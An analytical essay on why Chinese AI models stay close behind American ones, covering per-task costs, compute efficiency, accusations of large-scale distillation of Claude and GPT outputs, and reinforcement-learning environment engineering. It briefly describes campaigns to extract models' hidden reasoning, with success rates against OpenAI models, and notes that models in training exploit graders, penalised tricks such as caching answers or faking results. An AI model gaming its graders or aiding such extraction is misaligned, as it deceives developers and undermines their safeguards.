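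K3 loses its price advantage on long office projects. At $10.57 per task, it was one of the most expensive models on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis attributes the high cost to K3's token prices, its greater output and the number of turns it took. K3 averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 met 51% of the graders' criteria, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the extra work improved its results.

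DeepSeek's V4 Flash is the best evidence for a real Chinese advantage. In a chart that Willison describes, it is the only model at the cheap end, and the models that beat it cost $0.40 to $3 per task. But the models he lists as no better and ten times as expensive are also Chinese: MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and K3 on its low setting. Their developers face the same export controls as DeepSeek, so scarcity alone can't explain why V4 Flash is so much cheaper.

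Prices are also an unreliable measure of compute, because a company can choose its profit margin. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a similar price. For tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This was an improvement for DeepSeek, whose older models trailed American ones on both cost and performance in CAISI's earlier evaluation.

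Later that month, DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's prices by 75%, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the cut applied equally to all kinds of token, it would have made V4-Pro 65 to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks, although V4-Pro needed no less computation than before.

Some Chinese models are also no longer cheap. Moonshot charges the same per token for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Huxiu calculates in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost 16 times as much on K3.1 Pro as on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates. Moonshot is evidently selling K3.1 Pro on its capability rather than on a low price.

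### Efficiency in training

The short lag depends more on how much compute it takes to create a capable model than on the price per task. V4-Pro allows a rough test. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seven times as many as V4-Pro's pre-training.

Part of that saving comes from DeepSeek's model being eight months newer. If methods improve threefold a year, eight months of general progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.1, which leaves DeepSeek 3.3 times as efficient as the trend. If methods improve tenfold a year, general progress reduces it by a factor of 4.6, and DeepSeek is 1.5 times as efficient as the trend.

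Both results are probably somewhat high because the figure for V4-Pro leaves out attention and post-training, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek rates V4-Pro more favorably than CAISI does, at three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, but CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. An advantage of 1.5 to 3.3 times would account for much of the remaining factor. Some of that advantage may not be efficiency, though, because any help DeepSeek got from the outputs of American models would also raise the number.

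## The view that training on American models' outputs closes the gap

Some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers may come from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, in this case an American one's. The developer benefits from research and computing that somebody else paid for. Some American officials believe this is the main reason Chinese models trail by only months. The few available measurements suggest that distillation saves a lot of compute on narrow skills and a more modest amount overall, but still enough to account for the leftover factor.

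### Answers, reasoning and grades

In the original form of distillation, a model in training (the student) learns to match the probability that a stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all those probabilities, so a rival can only collect the text and train a student on it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* notes that people usually mean this looser practice when they say that Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude.

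In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the good ones token by token, as in pre-training. The student learns the teacher's style as well as its skills. Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

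Reasoning traces are more useful than bare answers because a full chain of thought gives the student every step to imitate. American companies therefore hide their models' chains of thought. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

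A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. DeepSeek's software could check R1's answers to mathematics problems automatically, but many tasks have no simple check. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking any feature. Judging whether such an attempt succeeded takes a very capable model. The teacher's scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning, and the student is trained without the teacher's own solution. CNAS adds that developers use strong models to remove errors and duplicates from their training data.

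### Why copying is cheaper than discovery

Trial and error works badly when a model almost never succeeds. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training program compares their rewards. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the program learns nothing about which to prefer. For a model that answers correctly with probability p,

share of questions with at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)^16

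If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that share is 1.6%, so nearly all the computing goes to waste. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions first raises its success rate to one in ten, the share rises to 81%.

The computing needed to find one good solution differs just as much. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts writes ten million tokens for each right answer, while a teacher that succeeds half the time writes 20,000. The teacher also runs on its own company's chips, which helps a developer that has money but can't buy enough hardware. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

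A small set of examples can change how a model reasons. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports that a model distilled on fewer than 920 examples reasoned better than both the original model and versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model used many more logical connectors and looked at problems from several perspectives.

### What the accusers allege

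In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from Claude in over 16 million exchanges. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |
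| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic concludes that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its counts deserve some weight, but it competes with these companies and can't see what they did with the answers. SCSP also cautions that nobody has independently verified the numbers.

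The American government went further on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies say that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation greatly shortened development and cut its cost.

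The advisory lists the models whose outputs some of the companies used. DeepSeek supposedly took data from twelve models for V3 and R1, but two of them, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out more than five months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating its models during 2025, but in that case those two don't help explain how the original R1 caught up with o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

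OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September and describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, first seen in the first week of July. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the campaign to Moonshot. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so anything it gained this way would mostly have helped later models.

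Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents in November. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes several projects. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate a group of AI agents.

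These documents are good evidence that distillation from American models is common in China, since the researchers described it in their own papers. They are much weaker evidence of how the strongest Chinese models were made, because the projects mostly concern smaller models and particular skills. Reuters also found that, in government documents, officials encourage distillation in general as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

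### What China and the companies answer

China rejected the July accusation and said its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). It also dismissed the agencies' claims in September. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

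Chinese officials were less categorical in private. An American official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

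*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, claimed Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia disputed this by pointing to the release dates, 1 July for Fable and 15 July for K3. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record.

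Xia's dates make the accusation look weaker than it is. Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June, so Moonshot had just over five weeks to use its answers. That was too little time to pre-train a large model on them, given that DeepSeek's V3 took 55 days, but enough to add some examples to post-training. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers remained doubtful, with several pointing to a lack of evidence and some to K3's technical innovations.

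### How much compute it saves

The clearest public measurement of how much a model can learn from another model's outputs comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on AIME, on an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

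| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student got within about seven points of R1 on AIME, while the smallest scored little more than a third as much. Size mattered far less on MATH, where even the smallest student scored 83.9%. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student scored 33.8%, only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

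This training was extremely cheap. One pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

which is about 0.02% of V3's pre-training. That leaves out the cost of generating the examples and, more importantly, Alibaba's own pre-training of the Qwen model. Distillation replaced much of the trial and error, but someone still had to supply a capable base model.

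Epoch AI also estimated how much pre-training compute a model would need to get the same scores without distillation. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The saving varies too much between the two tests to be a general measure of efficiency. One plausible reason is that a model can learn how to solve mathematics problems from relatively few examples but needs a great deal of text to learn scientific facts.

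The evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could account for at most that factor of six. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. But OpenAI has full access to the larger models, and the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests.

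Epoch AI bases its guess of a severalfold but not tenfold saving on this evidence. If distillation lets a developer reach the same ability with a third of the compute, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold. The table applies the lag formula to such savings, again assuming that the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Compute needed with distillation | Predicted lag in months | Predicted lag if new methods also arrive 4.3 months late |
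|---|---|---|
| The same | 11 | 13 |
| Half | 8 | 10 |
| A third | 6 | 8 |
| A sixth | 2 | 4 |

A two- or threefold saving would therefore explain a lag of about seven months, even if Chinese developers were not unusually efficient. If the saving were sixfold, Chinese models should trail by only two to four months, which is at or below the low end of most estimates. Either the true saving is smaller, or Chinese developers have other disadvantages that cancel part of it. The calculation also assumes that distillation saves compute at every stage of development, although it mostly helps in post-training.

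### How much data the companies took

The amount of training data depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples totaled 20 billion tokens. Under Lambert's assumption, the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would total 290 to 720 billion tokens.

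These figures may overstate the amount of useful text. An agent usually sends the whole history of its task back to the model at each step, so the same words can appear in many exchanges. Some of the tokens would also have gone into grading or sorting existing data rather than writing new examples.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than the others, to have a negligible effect on V4. By his own assumption, though, they would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students, so volume alone doesn't rule out an effect. DeepSeek divided the exchanges among several purposes, and V4 was already a far better model than the Qwen students had been before their training. These are stronger reasons to doubt that the data had much effect.

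### What a student can't get from a teacher

Epoch AI expects that a model trained on the outputs of one a hundred times larger could not retain the same broad range of abilities. This limit matters less for the leading Chinese models, which are large. Kimi K3, for example, is large enough to learn whatever Moonshot can extract from American models.

A more serious problem is that the student improves mainly on the kinds of task the developer chooses to ask the teacher about. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more closely tuned to particular benchmarks and weaker elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, adds that distillation can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or unfamiliar tasks. Chinese models do seem to be nearer the frontier in science and programming than on the abstract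 puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests. But CNAS points out that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers put their scarce chips into the skills that customers pay for.

More data from a better teacher doesn't always help either. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse, because new examples interact with the rest of the training data in unexpected ways. In *How distillation is used today*, he says that the teams behind the best open sets of reasoning examples have struggled to replace their teachers with the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often the better teacher.

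Companies can also withhold the models that rivals would train on. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a Chinese developer could not buy its answers. Companies can hide the reasoning of the models they release, and they are getting better at it. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Rivals may find methods that OpenAI didn't test.

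A model trained on another model's outputs still needs trial and error afterwards. It learns to recover from mistakes by practising on the kinds it makes itself, which the other model's answers don't contain. In reinforcement learning, it therefore has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. Interconnects lists three rounds of reinforcement learning after the initial fine-tuning of Z.ai's GLM-5, covering reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour.

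*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, objects to the accusers' case mainly on the grounds that distilled examples mostly give the model a starting point, and reinforcement learning then produces the big gains. The examples aren't strictly necessary, since the first version of R1 learned to reason without any to copy. In the researcher's experience, the bottlenecks are varied practice tasks and reliable grading.

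CNAS reasonably replies that a student model that starts with better examples can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns more from each round of reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training multiply each other's effect, as in the example where a better start raised the share of useful questions from 1.6% to 81%. R1's first version started from V3, which could already solve about one AIME problem in six. A better start would help much more on long agentic tasks that a model almost never completes.

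### Shortcut or core strategy

Some Chinese labs have forced models to reveal information that their owners meant to hide, and Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that American companies and officials are wrong to call this "distillation". He would call it abuse or jailbreaking. Distillation means training on another model's outputs, which is normal practice, particularly among small companies and university researchers. Lambert fears that rules against it would hurt American researchers and start-ups more than China.

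His examples show that distillation is widespread. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled from OpenAI. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo was trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models. American labs with a stronger unreleased model can also train other models on its outputs.

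It can also be hard to say what counts as training on an American model's outputs. A developer might use GPT to create examples for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, use that program to prepare a huge collection of documents, and then train a new model on the collection. GPT has contributed to the final model, but nobody could say how many months of progress it was worth.

The Zyphra researcher adds that American labs pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which is another way of learning from a teacher. The researcher says Chinese labs ask American models instead because it is cheaper. If so, much of what distillation saves is money for expert data, not compute. CNAS, by contrast, thinks China's industry for such data is underdeveloped, which would make American models harder to replace. AI Proem heard in Beijing that Chinese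 labs there buy parts of American data sets once an exclusivity period ends, which would give them another substitute for American models.

The accusers' best answer is that technically skilled companies in a very competitive market would not run such large campaigns for no benefit. CNAS argues that doing so would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies had to stop relying on shortcuts.

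That is a good argument that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because distillation is cheap enough to be worth doing for a small gain. At Wu and Zhou's price for typical agent use of Claude Fable 5, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost at most about 4 million yuan, or $550,000. Even at ten times that, the bill would have been about 4% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* likewise argues that Moonshot would distil from Claude even if it helped only a little. The article judges that Claude, and probably Fable in particular, contributed to K3 but doesn't come close to explaining all of K3's capabilities. Lambert thinks the contribution was smaller still, and doubts that Moonshot had time to use Fable at all.

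Some of those most worried about distillation accept that its effect is uncertain. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the companies involved but describe the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed". According to CNAS, a proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

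Comparisons between companies give little support to the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had over 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. Yet MiniMax-M3 was no better than DeepSeek's V4 Flash in the chart Willison described, and it cost about ten times as much per task. DeepSeek may have used other models as teachers, or used Claude in ways Anthropic missed, so this comparison is only a rough check.

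The timing also fits poorly with the strongest version of the claim. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 and most of the other companies' from mid-2025 onwards. The lead therefore grew while, by the agencies' account, more Chinese companies were learning from American models. Distillation could still have helped R1, and the lead might have grown faster without it.

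## The view that progress now depends more on engineering than on research ideas

The Zyphra researcher thinks the real bottlenecks are varied practice tasks and reliable grading. If so, the lag may be short because progress now depends more on engineering than on new ideas. Much recent progress has come from agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on long tasks that involve tools. The basic method has been public since DeepSeek described it in January 2025. The remaining work is hard, and consists of building thousands of practice tasks, writing graders that a model can't exploit and keeping many machines in use. On this view, a large and capable staff can do that work almost as well in Beijing as in San Francisco, and needs fewer chips for it than for inventing new methods.

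In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Kourabi and Patel give some evidence that this kind of training matters. By their account, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A rival with a decent base model could have followed OpenAI without matching its pre-training. But Kourabi and Patel also think Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pre-training runs, so post-training was not the only way to improve.

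### How a model practises

For example, to train a model to fix bugs, its developer first builds an RL environment, which is a simulated task with tools and automatic grading. The environment includes a copy of a real program from before a programmer fixed a bug in it, the other software the program needs, a description of the bug, and a set of tests that grade the model's fix.

The model then attempts the task many times, each time in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer where mistakes do no harm. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The grader scores each result, the training program updates the model the way R1's did, and the cycle repeats with more tasks.

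Finding good tasks takes a lot of work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and software runs the tests before and after the programmer's fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards and nothing else breaks. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5% of the proposed changes. Developers can create more tasks by adding bugs to working programs and checking that a test then fails.

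### Idle chips and stale attempts

Attempts at long tasks vary enormously in length. Suppose a developer can run 100 attempts at once, of which 90 take 10 minutes, nine take 30 minutes and one takes two hours. In synchronous training, the update has to wait for all 100. The attempts use

90 × 10 + 9 × 30 + 1 × 120 = 1,290 slot-minutes

out of the 12,000 available, so 89% of the capacity is idle.

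Asynchronous training starts a new attempt as soon as an old one ends, so all 100 slots stay busy and complete 100 attempts every 13 minutes on average. However, some chips have to update the model. If a fifth of them do that, the other 80 slots take 16 minutes to complete 100 attempts, which is still over seven times as fast as waiting for every attempt to end. The actual gain is smaller, because chips process many attempts at once and run slightly faster when fewer remain.

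However, the model now changes during an attempt. If the chips that generate attempts receive every update, a two-hour attempt spans about seven updates, and its early steps come from an outdated version of the model. Learning from such attempts can make training unstable. According to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai records which versions produced each attempt and discards the attempt if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. A limit of five updates would exclude every two-hour attempt in the example. Tasks that take that long are probably among the hardest, so a strict limit could stop the model from learning what it most needs to learn.

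Moonshot deals with slow attempts differently. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that K3's training system pauses once a set fraction of the attempts have finished, updates the model and resumes the unfinished ones in the next round. With a threshold of 90%, the first round in the example would last ten minutes instead of two hours. The resumed attempts are also partly stale, because they began before the update, and Moonshot limits the damage with an extra term in the training formula.

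DeepSeek also has to cope with interruptions, since its cluster can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting the interrupted attempts would bias the training toward short answers, because long attempts are more likely to be interrupted. If interruptions come at random, once an hour on average, 85% of ten-minute attempts finish undisturbed but only 14% of two-hour ones do. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the system therefore saves every token as the model produces it and continues from the last one. The system also logs each command run in a sandbox, along with its result, and replays the recorded results after an interruption, because running some commands twice would change the outcome.

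### Graders and mismatched software

A model that learns by trial and error will find any way to score well without doing the work. When K3 practised writing code for AI chips, Moonshot's grader rewarded fast, correct programs but penalised several tricks, such as storing the answers to earlier inputs or calculating with less precision. K3 got no reward for web projects that failed to build or for faking the result. Z.ai uses a second AI agent to inspect its command-line tasks for shortcuts before the model practises on them.

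Many useful tasks have no test that a program can run. DeepSeek has V4 itself grade such work against written criteria, and trains the model's grading along with its other abilities. Z.ai combines fixed rules with two kinds of model-based grader, one of which gives steadier scores but is easier to fool than the other.

A sandbox crash can make a good attempt by the model look like a bad one, so Z.ai excludes attempts that failed because of a crash. This leaves gaps in the group of attempts that the training program compares. If more than half the group is still valid, Z.ai fills the gaps by repeating valid attempts. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

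The hardest faults to spot may be those between two pieces of software. One program serves the model while it makes its attempts, and another updates it. They hold the same parameters but can calculate slightly different probabilities. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes one reason, which is that Z.ai used 16-bit numbers for training and faster 8-bit numbers for generating attempts. In GLM-5's training on reasoning problems, Z.ai checked each token with the ratio

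mismatch = probability in the training program / probability in the serving program

and ignored tokens for which it fell outside the range from 0.5 to 2. If the two programs give a token probabilities of 5% and 2%, for example, the ratio is 2.5 and the token doesn't count.

GLM-5's sparse attention caused a worse problem. The fast software that picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries didn't always pick the same ones from the same input, and performance collapsed after a few training steps. Z.ai fixed this by using a slightly slower standard function that always gives the same result for the same input.

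### What Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek built

The developers disclose different things, so the figures in the table show the size of the effort rather than a ranking.

| Model | Practice tasks | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub | reinforcement learning that cost over 10% as much as pre-training |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | over 10,000 software tasks in nine programming languages, and thousands of command-line tasks | over 1,000 attempts at once |
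| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | training for more than ten specialist models | hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once in a single cluster |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | sandboxes based on 1,505,678 different disk images | 51,219,741 sandboxes in total, including those for evaluation |

Smaller Chinese developers have similar systems. The short-video company Kuaishou can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). Meituan calls environments "a defining component of agentic systems" in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

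Moonshot built up its method over about a year. *Kimi K2* describes reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments and a system for generating agentic tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added joint training on text and images, as well as groups of agents that divide a task and work in parallel. For K3, Moonshot trained nine versions of the model, one for each of three fields at each of three levels of reasoning effort, then combined them into one.

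K3's sandboxes show how much ordinary systems work this involves. Moonshot's earlier, lighter sandboxes shared parts of the host computer's operating system, and aggressive agents could crash it. K3 used small virtual machines instead. A sandbox may spend 98% of its time waiting for the model to produce its next step, so Moonshot built sandboxes that can be suspended in 133 milliseconds and resumed in 49, and that use no processor time or memory while suspended. Such savings helped Moonshot run reinforcement learning experiments on million-token texts with only a few hundred AI chips.

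Z.ai put a similar amount of work into its search tasks. It collected over two million web pages, linked the people, places and things they mention, and had a model write questions that require several linked facts. It then removed every question that a model without search tools answered correctly in any of eight tries. A question that the model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 57% chance of being removed.

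This work depends partly on American models. For mathematics and science, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. An American model's success helped show that a problem was hard but solvable, even if GLM-5 never trained on the answer.

### Who does the work

Chinese labs rely heavily on students. Lambert (2026), in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, argues that this suits the field because the main task has shifted from enlarging mixture-of-experts models to scaling up reinforcement learning and then to building agents. Each shift requires people to learn a lot quickly and drop old assumptions, and Lambert thinks students are good at both. According to a summary of the essay, *Lambert* (2026), the places Lambert visited in 36 hours included Z.ai, Moonshot, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University,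 and students worked there as peers.

Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) gives a similar account. Many of the core researchers its author met were officially interns still working on their doctorates, and the article calls these interns "the workhorses of China's leading labs". Their internships last one or two years and give them full access to data, computing and internal systems. These impressions come from short, arranged visits. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of Lambert's group, warns that the labs were doing their best to look good.

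Lower pay also makes labour-intensive work more attractive. By Epoch AI's estimates of junior salaries, DeepSeek could hire 1.75 to 3.5 researchers for what OpenAI or Anthropic pays one. The AI Futures Project's objection that extra researchers have to wait for chips applies less to people who build practice tasks and sandboxes, because these run mostly on ordinary processors.

A good organisation can matter more than a published recipe. DeepSeek had published how it trained R1, yet the Allen Institute for AI took about ten months, until November 2025, to release its own reasoning model, Olmo 3. DeepSeek had matched o1 in 130 days without a published method to follow. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that the complexity of Olmo 3's training was straining the institute's organisational capacity. The comparison is only suggestive, because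 the institute is a non-profit with modest resources and it added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek's.

### Buying practice tasks

According to the summary of Lambert's essay, Chinese labs build their reinforcement learning data rather than buy it. Kourabi and Patel, however, think that Surge, an American data supplier with revenue close to $1 billion a year, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. They also think that such environments "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Z.ai says it developed some of its science and mathematics problems with outside suppliers. The labs probably build most of their software environments and buy some of the expert questions.

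More than 35 companies sell RL environments. A simpler one, such as a working copy of a website, costs about $20,000, and a developer can reuse it for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these website copies. Three hundred would cost $6 million, about 3% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025.

Automation could make environments cheaper still. In *CrossEnv* (2026), a language model used about 206 million tokens to build 100 environments, which yielded 51,566 candidate tasks. That is about 4,000 tokens per task, or four cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The count excludes the work of turning candidates into finished tasks and checking them. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a system using Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about three minutes to build an environment and succeeded 93% of the time. Neither result shows that the environments are good enough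 to train a frontier model.

The supporting software also spreads quickly. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Moonshot and a partner released K3's sandbox system on 27 July under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. Z.ai's reinforcement learning framework is public too. Public code saves other Chinese developers from repeating the work, but American developers can use it too.

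### How much compute practice takes

Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. They take this as a sign that Chinese developers were still early in scaling up reinforcement learning. But they also think the share was below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so low shares were not unique to Chinese developers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a share above 10% and steady improvement as the share grew.

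A rough calculation shows why the share could be so small. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters. If it made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and wrote 100,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the tasks would take

8 × 40 billion × 32 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10²² operations

or 0.15% of the model's pre-training. The attempts and their length are illustrative, and the sum leaves out attention, which is expensive on long texts. The share of chip time is also larger than the share of operations, because processing units are idle for much of the time when a model generates text.

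A small share of compute can have a large effect, as R1's reinforcement learning showed. A developer with few chips can therefore keep up in post-training as long as the leader uses little compute for it. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 5 for post-training, while the follower has 10 for pre-training. The follower can match the leader's post-training with half as much compute as it uses for its own pre-training. If the leader raises its post-training to 50 units, the follower would need five times its pre-training compute to match it.

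The computation required is likely to rise as tasks become more numerous and longer. Ten times as many tasks, each ten times as long, would increase the operations for one pass a hundredfold, to 15% of those used in GLM-5's pre-training. The engineering view therefore explains the short lag of 2025 and early 2026 better than it supports a forecast that the lag will stay short.

### Engineering as a barrier

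Even if progress depends mostly on engineering, the leaders may be better placed to do it. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that a shortage of chips slows each round of trial and correction, the source of much of the improvement. American companies also have more customers doing serious work. When a model fails at that work, its developer learns what to train next. The improved model then attracts more such customers, and a follower finds it hard to start the same cycle.

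User data is clearly valuable. Kourabi and Patel say it let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models without a big lab's resources. China has many users, but consumer chats are a poor substitute for data from professionals using an agent for hours. Open weights may worsen the shortage of this data, because a company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers doesn't have to send Moonshot any record of the model's mistakes.

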